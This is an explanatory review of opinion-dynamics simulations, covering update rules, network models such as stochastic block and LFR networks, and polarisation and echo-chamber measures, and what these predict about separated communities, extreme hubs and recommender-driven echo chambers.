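# Opinion polarisation in networks with separate communities and extreme hubs: what simulations predict about recommender-driven echo chambers

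## What do these simulations contain, and how do they measure polarisation?

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people influence one another's opinions and how opinions across a whole population change as a result. Its first mathematical models date from the 1950s. Physicists, computer scientists, economists and psychologists now work on it, mostly using the same method. They represent people as points in a network, give each person a number that stands for an opinion, and choose a formula for how that number changes when one person hears from another. A computer then applies the formula many thousands of times.

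Much of this work tries to explain polarisation, the division of a population's opinions into opposed camps, and echo chambers, parts of a network where people hear mostly opinions close to their own. Social media made it urgent to understand both. Platforms use recommenders, algorithms that choose which posts a user sees or suggest accounts to follow, and these may steer people towards others who already agree with them. Follows and friendships also cluster into communities, and some accounts with enormous audiences hold extreme views. Researchers can easily run a simulated platform with and without its extreme influencers, which nobody can do with a real one.

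The method's weakness is that its results depend heavily on the formula. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025) point out in their review of the field, *Opinion dynamics*, that models with different assumptions about how one person influences another lead to different, sometimes conflicting, conclusions about where polarisation comes from.

### Six agents and a hub

A small example network has six simulated people, or agents, named H, A, B, C, D and E. H, A and B all know one another, as do C, D and E. H also knows C and D. There are no other ties, so the network has eight in all.

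Network researchers call the agents nodes and the ties edges, and an agent's degree is the number of its ties. H has degree 4, C and D have 3, and A, B and E have 2. H is the hub, an agent with far more ties than most, though the gap is much larger on a real platform. A follow, unlike a friendship, runs one way, so simulated follower networks give each tie a direction. The convention for drawing that direction varies. In the notation of Starnini and colleagues, an arrow from i to j means that i hears j, whereas in the survey *Opinion Dynamics* by Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), it means that i influences j.

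H, A and B form one community and C, D and E another. A community is a group of agents with many more ties among themselves than to the rest of the network, though in an example this small the margin is slim, with three ties inside each group and two between them. Mixing, written q, is the share of a community's ties that go outside it. H, A and B have eight tie ends between them (4 + 2 + 2), and two of these lead to the other community, so q = 0.25. The other community has the same q. Complete separation would be q = 0. The crossing ties are unevenly spread across agents. They make up half of H's ties, a third of C's and D's, and none of anyone else's, so all contact between the two communities passes through the hub, H.

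A low q does not prove much by itself, since a community that contains nearly everyone will have few outside ties whatever happens. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, therefore compares the ties inside communities with the number to expect if the same agents kept their degrees but formed their ties at random. In a network of m ties, two agents with degrees $k_i$ and $k_j$ would then share $k_i k_j / 2m$ ties on average; for H and C that is 4 × 3 / 16 = 0.75. The resulting score is modularity. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) gives it in a form that suits hand calculation:

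$$Q = \sum_k \left( e_k - a_k^2 \right)$$

Here $e_k$ is the share of all ties that lie inside community k, and $a_k$ is the share of all tie ends that belong to its members. Each triangle holds three of the eight ties and half of the tie ends, so Q = 2 × (0.375 − 0.25) = 0.25.

When two communities hold equal shares of the tie ends, the formula simplifies to Q = 1/2 − q. Modularity is then zero at q = 0.5, where ties cross between communities as often as expected by chance. With four equal communities, the formula becomes Q = 3/4 − q, and modularity doesn't reach zero until q = 0.75. A mixing of 0.5 therefore means no community structure in a study with two equal communities, but fairly clear structure in a study with four. *Community detection algorithms* (2009) derives the same limits in a different way, and notes that most work on a standard test network of four communities had wrongly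 assumed a limit of 1/2 instead of 3/4.

Homophily, unlike the properties described so far, involves opinions: it is the tendency of ties to join agents with similar ones. Two communities can be well separated without any homophily if both contain the same mixture of views.

### One round of a simulation

Once the network and the starting opinions are in place, the program repeats a short loop.

1. An agent hears one or more others. These may be all its neighbours, or one neighbour at random, or whichever ones a feed recommender (an algorithm that chooses which posts an agent sees) puts in front of it.
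2. The agent changes its opinion according to the update rule.
3. In some models the agent then rewires: it drops one tie and forms another, perhaps on the advice of a follow recommender, an algorithm that suggests new ties.
4. The program moves on to the next agent or the next round, until opinions stop moving or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

In the third step, Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, delete one old tie for every new one. They do so partly because people have limited attention, and partly to keep the number of ties constant, so that the effect of a denser network isn't mistaken for an effect of the recommender.

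The order in which agents update also matters. If two agents at +0.8 and −0.8 each copy the other, they swap opinions forever when they update at the same time (synchronously), but agree after the first copy when they take turns (asynchronously). Few of the rules researchers use are this sensitive to the order of updating, but a result from one scheme does not automatically carry over to the other. Most simulations also involve chance, at least in who meets whom, so researchers run them repeatedly and report averages.

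### Four families of update rule

The oldest family is repeated averaging, usually under the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot. Every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it hears, its own included:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

The opinion of agent i at time t is $x_i(t)$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that i gives to j; each agent's weights add up to 1. In this example, opinions range from −1 to +1, with 0 as neutral. H, A and B start at +0.8, C, D and E start at −0.8, and each agent gives equal weight to itself and each neighbour. In the first round, H averages its own opinion with those of its four neighbours and falls from 0.8 to 0.16. C and D move to −0.4, while A, B and E don't change because their neighbours all agree with them. In the second round, A and B fall to 0.59 because H has moved. Over later rounds, all six opinions converge to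 0.

Averaging always ends in consensus if a path of influence connects every agent to every other and the agents don't swap opinions in an endless cycle. After $t$ steps, the remaining disagreement has shrunk roughly in proportion to $|\lambda_2|^t$, where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. This eigenvalue is close to 1 when communities barely mix, so they take longer to agree, but under this rule separation prevents agreement only if it is complete.

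Real populations do not converge like that, and the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen proposed a simple reason, which is that people stay attached to where they started:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t) + (1-\lambda_i)\, x_i(0)$$

Here $\lambda_i$, between 0 and 1, is the agent's susceptibility (unrelated to the eigenvalue). When it is 1, the formula reduces to plain averaging. An agent with a susceptibility of 0 never changes its opinion and is called a stubborn agent or, by many physicists, a zealot. Suppose two agents start at +0.8 and −0.8, weight each other and themselves equally, and have a susceptibility of 0.5. They settle at +0.4 and −0.4, because the average of their opinions is always 0 and each keeps half of its original opinion. In this model, disagreement can persist even in a fully connected network.

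In bounded-confidence models agents average too, but they ignore anyone whose opinion lies further away than a threshold ε. The version by Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and co-workers picks two agents at a time and, if $|x_i - x_j| \le \varepsilon$, moves both:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \mu\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad x_j \leftarrow x_j + \mu\,(x_i - x_j)$$

The step size μ lies between 0 and 0.5. In Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause's model, all agents instead move simultaneously to the average of the opinions within their threshold. *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (Kataoka, Euzenat and Hasebe, 2026) gives an example on a scale from 0 to 1. Alice is at 1.0, Bob at 0.6 and Celia at 0.4, and the threshold is 0.4, so Alice listens to Bob and ignores Celia. With μ = 0.5, Alice and Bob both move to 0.8. If we extend the example, Alice is now only 0.4 away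 from Celia, so the two can influence each other. Intermediaries like Bob strongly influence the outcome in these models. Small steps keep agents in the middle for longer, which brings more outliers back towards the centre, while large steps empty the middle early and leave the outliers isolated.

The threshold ε matters most. Starnini and colleagues collect results showing that a very large population with opinions spread evenly from 0 to 1 reaches complete consensus under the pairwise rule once ε exceeds 0.5. Under the all-at-once rule, the critical value is about 0.2 when the average degree grows without limit and 0.5 when it stays constant. All these thresholds double on a scale from −1 to +1. Below the critical value, the population splits into clusters that no longer influence one another.

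Under averaging, anchored averaging and bounded confidence, every new opinion is a mixture of existing or original ones, so no agent can move outside the population's initial range of opinions. These rules can preserve a division or sharpen it into clusters, but they cannot produce extremists from a population of moderates.

Attraction-repulsion rules can. Axelrod, Daymude and Forrest (2021), in *Preventing Extreme Polarization of Political Attitudes*, give every agent a tolerance T and a responsiveness R:

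$$x_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} x_i + R\,(x_j - x_i) & \text{if } |x_i - x_j| \le T \\ x_i - R\,(x_j - x_i) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Opinions range from 0 to 1 and cannot move past either end. With T = 0.15 and R = 0.25, an agent at 0.4 who meets someone at 0.5 moves a quarter of the way towards them, to 0.425. If it meets someone at 0.1, who is further away than T, it moves away to 0.475. The probability that two agents interact halves with every additional distance E between them. But when they do interact, a repelled agent moves further than an attracted one, because the step is a fraction of the distance.

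A small change in T can abruptly change the outcome. Axelrod and colleagues started 100 agents with opinions in a bell curve around 0.5. With T = 0.25, a moderate majority formed but slowly dissolved, and after 2.5 million steps its members had split equally between the two extremes. This happened because moderates repelled by one extreme moved out of the central group's reach and ended up at the opposite extreme. With T = 0.35 and the same starting opinions, about 90 moderates stayed in the centre for the entire run. With T at 0.55 or higher, everyone converged. Responsiveness changed the speed but rarely the outcome.

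In a fifth family, mutual reinforcement, agents who lean the same way push one another further from neutral. The model of Baumann and co-authors belongs to this family.

Laboratory evidence, as Starnini and colleagues summarise it, does not clearly favour any of these rules as a description of people. In one experiment on continuous opinions, the most common reaction was to keep one's opinion, followed by compromise and then adoption of the other person's opinion, which fits the anchored rule rather well. Reactions depended on the difference in confidence between two people, not the difference in their opinions. This counts against bounded confidence, although a study of simulated social media conversations found that people converged more with peers they felt close to. Repulsion has the weakest support. When Károly Takács and co-workers showed participants distant opinions, participants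 were more likely to move towards those opinions than away from them. A follow-up found only weak signs of repulsion, where strong disagreement and ideological difference coincided. Axelrod and colleagues themselves call the evidence mixed. Polarisation in a model therefore deserves more suspicion if it appears only because of repulsion.

### Artificial networks

Researchers sometimes run these rules on networks from real platforms, but more often they generate artificial networks so they can change one property while holding the others constant.

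The simplest network is the random network of Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi, in which every pair of agents has the same probability of a tie. Most agents have close to the average number of ties, so the network has almost no hubs, and it has no communities. A small-world network starts as a ring in which all agents have ties to their nearest neighbours, and then a few of the ties move to random places. Most ties remain local, but the shortcuts put every agent within a few steps of every other. Scale-free networks have hubs. In the standard model, by Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, agents join one at a time and prefer to attach to agents who already have many ties. The number of agents with k ties then falls off as a power law, $k^{-\gamma}$. With γ = 3, agents with twice as many ties are eight times as rare, but a few agents still have a very large number of ties.

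Simulations usually generate communities with the stochastic block model. It has two probabilities, $p_{in}$ for a tie between members of the same group and a lower $p_{out}$ for a tie between groups. Two groups of 500 with $p_{in}$ = 0.018 and $p_{out}$ = 0.002 give each agent about nine ties inside its group and one outside, so q = 0.1 and the modularity is 0.4. The basic model has no large hubs, because all agents in a group have the same chance of forming ties.

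*Benchmark graphs for testing community detection algorithms* (Lancichinetti, Fortunato and Radicchi, 2008) combined the two properties in what are now called LFR networks. Agents' degrees follow one power law and community sizes follow another. The program assigns agents to communities large enough to hold their inside ties, then shuffles ties until every agent has nearly the same chosen fraction of its ties outside its community. A hub therefore has more outside ties than other agents, but they make up nearly the same share of its total. The standard method does not produce hubs like H in the six-agent network, which has half its ties across the border while A and B have none, so researchers who want to study bridging hubs have to add them by hand.

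The fraction in the LFR recipe is written as μ, but researchers use that letter in opposite senses. Lancichinetti and colleagues use μ for the share of ties that leave the community, which is exactly the mixing q. Most later work follows them; *Selecting representative community partitions under modularity degeneracy* (2026), for instance, associates low μ with well-defined communities. Cinus and colleagues, who add opinions to LFR networks, use μ for separation, so a higher value splits the network further and q = 1 − μ. A network with μ = 0.05 therefore has nearly isolated communities under the first definition and thoroughly blended ones under the second. In bounded-confidence rules, μ instead stands for the size of the step, and its definition can still vary. Kataoka and colleagues present two such rules, where μ is the weight an agent gives to the others in one and the weight it keeps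 on itself in the other.

### Measures of division

The most common measure of polarisation is the standard deviation of opinions. On a scale from −1 to +1, it is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when half the population sits at each end. Starnini and colleagues suggest 0.577, the value for evenly spread opinions, as a sensible line between consensus and polarisation. Some authors instead report the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, and use other opinion scales. For example, the maximum variance of 0.25 in the work of Axelrod and colleagues describes the same state as a standard deviation of 1 here.

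Mean absolute opinion, the average of $|x_i|$, measures distance from neutral instead. If all six agents hold +0.8, the standard deviation is 0 and the mean absolute opinion is 0.8. This population has radicalised, meaning its opinions have moved away from neutral, but it has not split into opposed camps. Psychologists, however, have long used "group polarisation" for a group that moves together towards one extreme, and the double meaning has caused much confusion. Whether a model counts as polarising can therefore depend on the index. *Dynamics of opinion polarization* (2022) defines a model as polarising only with respect to a particular index, if at least one set of starting opinions leads to a worse value on that index.

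Neither number distinguishes two compact camps from a broad smear of opinions very well. For that there is the index of the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray. It starts from the antagonism between individuals and rises both when groups are far apart and when each group is internally alike. On a scale from −1 to +1, with $p_i$ as the share of the population at opinion $x_i$, the normalised version is

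$$P_\alpha = 2^{\alpha} \sum_{i,j} p_i^{1+\alpha}\, p_j\, |x_i - x_j|$$

The exponent α sets how much extra weight large, like-minded groups receive. At α = 0 the index is the average distance between two randomly chosen agents, which is closely related to the Gini index of inequality. *Dynamic opinion updating with endogenous networks* (2024) follows Esteban and Ray in keeping α above 0 and no higher than 1.6. For example, three agents at +0.8 and three at −0.8 score 0.8 for every α, while six agents evenly spaced from −1 to +1 score 0.78 at α = 0 but 0.26 at α = 1. With continuous opinions, one first has to sort agents into bins, as *A Formal Model for Polarization under Confirmation Bias in Social Networks* (2021) does, and the score then depends somewhat on the bin boundaries.

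All of these measures use only the list of opinions. Measuring an echo chamber also requires the network, because an echo chamber depends on who hears whom.

Cinus and colleagues define the neighbour correlation index as the Pearson correlation between each agent's opinion and the average opinion of the agents it has ties to or follows. At +1, that average rises linearly with the agent's own opinion. At 0, the two are uncorrelated, and negative values mean that agents mostly hear the other side. Starnini and colleagues use the same quantity as their formal criterion for echo chambers.

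The random walk controversy score covers longer distances and gives hubs a special role. *Quantifying Controversy in Social Media* introduced it to tell controversial topics on Twitter from harmless ones. *Quantifying Controversy in Social Media* (2015) divides the network into two sides, X and Y, and marks the accounts with the highest degree on each. A walker then starts at a random account and follows random ties until it hits one of the marked hubs. After many walks,

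$$RWC = P_{XX} P_{YY} - P_{XY} P_{YX}$$

where $P_{XY}$ is the probability that a walk which ended at a hub of Y had begun in X. Suppose nine in ten of the walks that end on each side also began there. The score is then 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8. If walks cross over half the time it is 0, and it turns negative when people are likelier to reach the other side's hubs than their own. The number of marked hubs is a matter of judgement: *Separating Polarization from Noise* (2021), for want of a general rule, takes ten per side in every network, while Cinus and colleagues take everyone above the 95th percentile of degree. In simulations the two sides are usually the agents above and below the neutral opinion.

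Both scores describe a network at a single moment. Kataoka and colleagues argue that an echo chamber needs three properties: members share an opinion, they listen mainly to one another, and their opinions do not drift apart over time. Nearly all measures omit the last property, reinforcement. The November 2026 version of their report corrects a programming error in the part that deals with reinforcement. The error had made every echo-chamber figure in the original paper incorrect. After the correction, five of the paper's six supported hypotheses remain supported.

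### The same opinions in different places

The example of the six agents shows how much the two kinds of measure can differ. The eight ties stay the same, and there are still three opinions of +0.8 and three of −0.8, so the only change is which agents hold which opinion.

| Agents at +0.8 | Agents at −0.8 | Ties between agents who agree | Standard deviation | Neighbour correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
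| H, A, B | C, D, E | 6 of 8 | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| H, C, D | A, B, E | 4 of 8 | 0.8 | −0.16 |
| H, A, E | B, C, D | 2 of 8 | 0.8 | −0.82 |

In the top row opinion follows community. A and B hear nothing but +0.8, E hears nothing but −0.8, C and D hear an average of −0.27, and only the hub gets a balanced diet, with an average of exactly 0. In the middle row H, A and B all hear an average of 0, though they do not agree with one another. In the bottom row E hears only the opposite of its own opinion, and so does B. The mean absolute opinion and the Esteban-Ray index are 0.8 throughout, and the modularity is 0.25 throughout, since no tie has moved. Someone with the opinion list and the community structure, but without the match between them, could not tell the three populations apart. (There are ten ways to divide these six agents three against three, and the top row is the only one with a positive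 correlation.)

Conversely, the neighbour correlation can be high when opinions barely differ. If the opinions in the top row shrink from ±0.8 to ±0.01, the standard deviation falls to 0.01, close to perfect consensus, but the neighbour correlation is still 0.84 because a correlation does not depend on the size of the differences. At complete consensus, it is undefined. A population can also be bitterly divided without having echo chambers. Divided opinions and echo chambers are therefore separate outcomes, and finding one in a simulation does not establish the other.

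## Do separate communities polarise on their own?

The simplest way to study separation is to take two communities of equal size, with no hubs, and vary only the mixing q. Each agent gives a share 1 − q of its attention to its own community and a share q to the other. Suppose all members of the first community hold the opinion +x and all members of the second hold −x. A member of the first community then hears an average opinion of (1 − q)x − qx = (1 − 2q)x. At q = 0 this average equals the member's own opinion, and at q = 0.5 it is zero because the two communities' opinions cancel.

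What happens next depends on the update rule. The two-community calculations below are unpublished illustrations worked out for this text. They assume that all agents in a community hold the same opinion and give no separate weight to their own current opinion.

### Averaging preserves a disagreement

Under plain averaging, the gap between the communities is multiplied by 1 − 2q every round. With q = 0.05 it halves about every seven rounds, and with q = 0.3 it falls by 60% in a single round. Both simulations end in consensus, but a researcher who stops the first one early could mistake slow agreement for lasting polarisation.

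Anchored averaging does leave a lasting gap. Let the communities' original opinions be +s and −s, and let L be the weight agents give to others (the susceptibility in Friedkin and Johnsen's formula), which leaves 1 − L for their original opinion. Opinions stop moving when x = L(1 − 2q)x + (1 − L)s, so the final opinion is

$$x = \frac{(1-L)\,s}{1-L(1-2q)}$$

For L = 0.8 this gives 0.71s at q = 0.05 and 0.29s at q = 0.3. Measured by standard deviation, the more separated network is more than twice as polarised. But agents in both networks end up more moderate than they started, and even complete separation only keeps them at s. If both communities start with the same mixture of views, their averages are equal and no value of q will make them differ.

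Under bounded confidence, the amount of mixing between communities hardly matters once each community agrees internally. If their opinions differ by more than the threshold ε, neither community influences the other, however many ties they share. If the difference is smaller than ε, any mixing above zero eventually merges the two opinions.

Averaging alone cannot push agents outwards. Banisch and Olbrich (2017), in *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback*, review several additional mechanisms that might. One, proposed by Dandekar and co-workers, is biased assimilation, in which agents accept evidence that supports their views and scrutinise evidence that doesn't. Above a critical level of bias, repeated averaging polarises the population, even if agents have no preference for similar partners.

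### Reinforcement produces extremes

In reinforcement models, an agent's opinion drifts back towards neutral unless others support it, and each neighbour pushes it towards the neighbour's own side. The push is tanh(ax), an S-shaped function of the neighbour's opinion x that levels off at −1 and +1. Extreme neighbours therefore push harder than moderate ones, but only up to a limit. With K as the overall strength of social influence, the first community's opinion changes at the rate

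$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + K(1-2q)\tanh(ax)$$

and comes to rest when x = K(1 − 2q)tanh(ax).

A neutral opinion always satisfies this condition. Close to neutral, tanh(ax) is roughly ax, so others push the opinion outwards at a rate of Ka(1 − 2q)x while it decays at a rate of x. Opposed camps can therefore exist only if Ka(1 − 2q) exceeds 1. With K = 3, a = 1 and q = 0.05, communities that start at +0.1 and −0.1 end at +2.67 and −2.67, whereas anchored averaging with L = 0.8 would have left them at +0.07 and −0.07.

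The camps must also survive disturbances. The dangerous one is a drift of both communities towards the same side, because mixing weakens the push on opinions only when the communities disagree. A small shared drift dies out only if Ka sech²(ax) is below 1, where sech²(ax) is the steepness of the S-curve at the agents' opinion relative to its steepness at neutral. This relative steepness is 1 at neutral and close to 0 at the extremes, so a drift that would grow in mild camps dies out in entrenched ones.

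| Ka | Opposed camps can exist below | Opposed camps withstand a shared drift below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | q = 0.17 | q = 0.12 |
| 3 | q = 0.33 | q = 0.27 |
| 10 | q = 0.45 | q = 0.40 |

Above the second limit, the communities are no longer divided, but their opinions are still extreme. With K = 3, a = 1 and q = 0.3, both communities end on the same side, at either +2.98 or −2.98, and nobody hears any opposition. These opinions are further from neutral than those of the camps at q = 0.05, so the mean absolute opinion is higher even though the standard deviation has fallen to zero.

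Separation does not guarantee a split either. If each community's initial lean is random, two completely separate communities will radicalise in the same direction half of the time. Some mixing makes a split less likely, because a community that starts close to neutral tends to follow the other one. Extreme hubs can also change the relationship between separation and extremism. In simulations of networks with such hubs, the computer scientists Donkers and Ziegler found that full separation limits extremism.

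### A model in which opinions choose the contacts

Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*, combined reinforcement with contacts that depend on opinion. Several later studies build on their model. It has no communities at the start. Each agent i follows the equation

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + K \sum_{j} A_{ij}(t)\,\tanh(a x_j)$$

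where $A_{ij}(t)$ is 1 if i hears j at time t and 0 otherwise. Opinions have no upper or lower limit. Baumann and colleagues interpret a as the controversialness of the issue, since at high a even a mild opinion exerts nearly full influence on others.

Contacts are "activity-driven", meaning that each agent becomes active in each round with its own fixed probability. These probabilities average about 0.04 and follow a power law between 0.01 and 1 with an exponent of 2.1, so most agents are rarely active and a few are active in nearly every round. An active agent contacts ten others, who all hear its opinion. It hears each of theirs in return with probability r (0.5 by default). All agents then update their opinions, and the program deletes the contacts before the next round. Each round advances opinions by only 0.01 time units, so contacts change much faster than opinions.

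Agent i contacts agent j with a probability proportional to $|x_i - x_j|^{-\beta}$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are their opinions and β is the homophily exponent. At β = 0 the choice is random. At β = 3, an agent is eight times as likely to contact one person as another whose opinion is twice as far from its own. Baumann and colleagues note that β can include the effect of platform algorithms as well as people's own preferences. The model therefore can't be used to separate the effect of a recommender from what its users would have done anyway.

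Simulations of 1,000 agents with opinions initially evenly spaced from −1 to +1 produced three regimes. The examples all use K = 3. With a = 0.05 and β = 2, every opinion returned to zero, a neutral consensus. With a = 3 and no homophily, the whole population moved to one side, far beyond the initial range. With a = 3 and β = 3, the population split into two camps on opposite sides of neutral.

For β = 0 they derived the critical controversialness, above which neutral consensus breaks down:

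$$a_c \simeq \frac{1}{(1+r)\,K\,m\,\bar{\nu}}$$

Here m is the number of contacts an active agent makes and $\bar{\nu}$ is the average activity. With K = 3 and the default settings, $a_c$ is about 0.54. The formula comes from the condition Ka > 1 in the two-community calculation at q = 0, with Ka multiplied by the average number of others an agent hears per round, (1 + r)m$\bar{\nu}$, which is about 0.6 here. It also locates the transition well for moderate homophily. So in this model controversialness and social influence largely determine whether opinions become extreme, and homophily determines whether the extremes lie on one side or on both.

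The polarised state eventually collapses into one-sided radicalisation. Baumann and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 250 agents at each setting and found that the state's average lifetime grows at least exponentially with β. At high β, the collapse comes too late to observe in a simulation. The camps last because agents with distant opinions almost never meet. Later researchers added random nudges to the model to break the camps up. Camps formed even when only a tenth of contacts were reciprocal, and when the initial opinions ran from −0.1 to +1.9.

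Baumann and colleagues then compared the model with three Twitter debates, on abortion (4,130 users), Obamacare (4,828) and gun control (1,838). For each topic, the data cover about a week around an event that drew attention to it, and exclude users with fewer than five tweets about it. They measured each user's opinion as the average political leaning of the news organisations the user linked to, from −1 to +1, and built the network from who follows whom.

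The model reproduced three patterns in the data. The distribution of opinions had two peaks. More active users held more extreme opinions, so the curve of activity against opinion was U-shaped. Users' opinions also matched the average opinion of their neighbours, forming two dense clusters of like-minded users that would not appear in a population without echo chambers.

This is encouraging but rather weak evidence for the mechanism. The curves match in shape, but the parameters differ between the comparisons: K = 3, a = 3 and β = 1 for the two peaks, K = 2 with the same a and β for the U-shape, and K = 2.5, a = 4.5 and β = 2 for the echo chambers. The sample included only controversies already known to be polarised, so the comparison could not test whether the model correctly predicts consensus on other topics. The U-shape, the most distinctive of the three patterns, arises in the model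 because active agents receive more feedback from agents who agree with them and so become more extreme. But people with extreme opinions may also tweet more to begin with, and one week of data is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Approval from the neighbours

Banisch and Olbrich show that fixed communities can sustain polarisation without any preference for similar partners. Their agents learn from approval. An agent expresses one of two opinions, +1 or −1, to a random neighbour, who agrees or disagrees. For each of the two opinions the agent keeps a value Q, which records how well others have received it, and after expressing one it updates that opinion's value:

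$$Q \leftarrow Q + \eta\,(R - Q)$$

The response R is +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement, and the learning rate η is usually 0.05. The agent expresses the opinion with the higher value, except that one time in ten it expresses the other. The agent's conviction is the difference between the two values.

If all of an agent's neighbours express +1, its value for +1 approaches 1 and its value for −1 approaches −1, which is the greatest possible conviction. This happens even if the neighbours are barely convinced, because the agent sees only which opinion they express. A group that leans slightly one way can therefore become certain without any new arguments.

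To test the role of the network, Banisch and Olbrich scattered agents at random over a square with sides of length 1 and tied together all pairs closer than a chosen distance, which produces local clusters with some ties between them. With 500 agents and a distance between 0.1 and 0.15, almost every network was connected and almost every run polarised. Plain averaging would have led to consensus on all of these connected networks. They then ran 200 agents on random networks of the same density but without local clusters, and the population reached consensus whenever the network was connected. Under this rule, polarisation therefore depends on the local clusters rather than the number of ties.

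They also derived an exact condition for stability. Two communities with opposite opinions are stable if every agent has at least half of its ties inside its own community, since it then gains nothing by switching. In very large communities of equal size, this holds up to q = 0.5. In smaller ones, some agent will by chance have mostly outside ties at a lower q, and when that agent switches, others may follow. For two communities of 50, their formula gives a 50% chance of stability at q ≈ 0.38.

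The simulations, 100 per setting, started with the communities in complete opposition and ran for 20,000 updates per agent. The division lasted up to roughly the level of mixing that the formula predicts, provided that agents learned slowly. It broke down at lower mixing when they learned quickly, because a short run of unusual responses could mislead them and start a cascade. This experiment tests whether an existing division lasts. The runs on the scattered networks, which started from random opinions, show that a division can also form.

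The limit of 0.5 is higher than the 0.27 and 0.33 in the reinforcement calculation for Ka = 3 because mild opinions count for more when agents can only express +1 or −1. Such agents sound equally certain whatever they privately think. This corresponds to an extremely high a, and both limits in the table approach 0.5 as a increases. Banisch and Olbrich conclude that moderate segregation is enough for polarisation, even when people regularly encounter views that challenge their own.

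A threshold rule has an effect in the same direction. In *Polarisation in online social networks* (Olaru, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, agents adopt the majority opinion around them if enough neighbours hold it, and sometimes replace ties to agents who disagree. Networks with a larger share of cross-community ties were less polarised. However, each community started with its own set of opinions, so this again mostly tests whether a division survives.

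### Few neighbours, or little attention to them

Communities aren't the only structure that can shield agents from the other side. Pérez-Martínez, Bauzá Mingueza and colleagues (2023), in *Polarized opinion states in static networks driven by limited information horizons*, kept every tie fixed and instead let agents divide their attention unequally:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + K \sum_j A_{ij}\, w_{ij}\, \tanh(x_j)$$

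The weight $w_{ij}$ is the share of attention that i gives to neighbour j. It falls with the distance between their opinions, at a rate that again depends on a homophily exponent β. Each agent's weights add up to 1, so having more neighbours doesn't increase the total social pressure on it. If all agents hold the same opinion, they return to neutral when K is at most 1 and radicalise together when K is higher.

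On random networks of 10,000 agents with ten ties each on average, values of K and β above 1 almost always produced stable polarisation. Polarisation could appear even at β = 0, when all neighbours influence an agent equally. With K = 10, this happened in random networks with few ties per agent, but quickly disappeared as the average number of ties rose. It also happened in small-world networks with ten ties per agent, if few ties were long-distance shortcuts.

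Pérez-Martínez and colleagues attribute this to limited information horizons. An agent with four neighbours may easily hear only one side by chance. A small neighbourhood can then radicalise, and its members support one another against the rest of the network. With many neighbours, or with shortcuts across the network, agents hear something closer to the population's average, and local leanings do not last. Neighbourhoods can radicalise even in a network without built-in communities, although clustering helps.

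The results also show why q should be defined by attention rather than ties. Pérez-Martínez and colleagues measured the share of an agent's ties that lead to the opposite side and the share of its attention that goes there. As β rose above 1, the share of ties increased towards 0.5, as if the population were fully mixed, while the share of attention vanished. At high K, an agent's opinion settles at ±K(1 − 2w), where w is the share of attention to the other side. This is the two-community formula with the S-curve at its limit and w as q. A researcher who had only the follower network of such a population would find neither communities nor echo chambers, and would probably predict agreement.

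Pérez-Martínez and colleagues fitted the model's opinion distributions to answers to ten questions from the 2016 American National Election Study, a large survey of US voters. The fits for the Mexican border wall, the 2010 health care law and birthright citizenship required a higher β than those for free trade or sending troops to fight ISIS. That ordering is plausible, and the model can produce intermediate opinions, which standard bounded-confidence models do not easily produce. But the survey did not record who talks to whom, so the fit cannot support the claims about network structure.

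Group conversation may strengthen the effect of limited exposure to other views. Pérez-Martínez, Lamata-Otín and colleagues (2025) found in *Social polarization promoted by sparse higher-order interactions* that group interactions can strongly increase polarisation in sparse networks, where they limit agents' exposure to dissent. In fully connected populations, group interactions can suppress polarisation, and larger groups suppress it more.

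### When more contact divides

With repulsion, contact between communities instead drives them apart. Under the attraction-repulsion rule of Axelrod and colleagues, this happens when two internally united communities are further apart than the tolerance T. Meetings within a community change nothing because the agents already agree, but every meeting between communities pushes the two agents further apart. Without mixing (q = 0) nobody moves, and more mixing only makes the communities reach the extremes sooner.

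Weron and Szwabiński (2022), in *Opinion Evolution in Divided Community*, studied a model with two opinions, +1 and −1, and two fully connected groups of 100 agents. Agents conform to their own group and oppose the other. Each agent consults four others and changes its opinion only if all four push it the same way. The groups start in complete agreement, as if they had reached the same view independently before meeting. This agreement can survive when there are few ties between the groups, but above a critical number of ties the groups move to opposite opinions. Occasional random changes of opinion make this split easier, unless they are so frequent that all order disappears. Weron and Szwabiński suggest that algorithms which separate hostile groups may therefore reduce polarisation.

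Hostility towards the other group can matter even if it is the weaker motive. In the model in *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions*, two parties of about equal size reach consensus when people see an unbiased sample of the population. If people see the other party more often than their own, the population may polarise. All these results depend on repulsion, which has weak laboratory support.

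Connections can, however, increase polarisation without repulsion. In *Polarisation in increasingly connected societies*, Pham, Redner and colleagues (2025) modelled leftists, centrists and rightists who differ in how involved they are. Each agent consults one random neighbour at a time. A centrist who consults an extremist joins that side with probability p, and an extremist who consults a centrist becomes a centrist with the lower probability 1 − p. Extremists also lose interest and return to the centre at a rate ε, whoever their neighbours are. Leftists and rightists have no effect on each other.

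The measure of polarisation is 1 minus the share of centrists, minus the square of the average leaning. It reaches 1 when there are no centrists and the two sides are equal. On ring networks of 100 agents, with p = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, polarisation rose as each agent's number of ties increased. In a very large, fully connected population, the share of centrists settles at ε/(2p − 1), which is 25% for these values.

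More ties probably cause the increase by connecting extremists to more centrists in distant parts of the ring. Neighbours in a sparse ring tend to be alike, so extremists are mostly in contact with other extremists and recruit too few centrists to replace those who lose interest. The extra ties don't add conversations, since agents in this model still consult one neighbour at a time.

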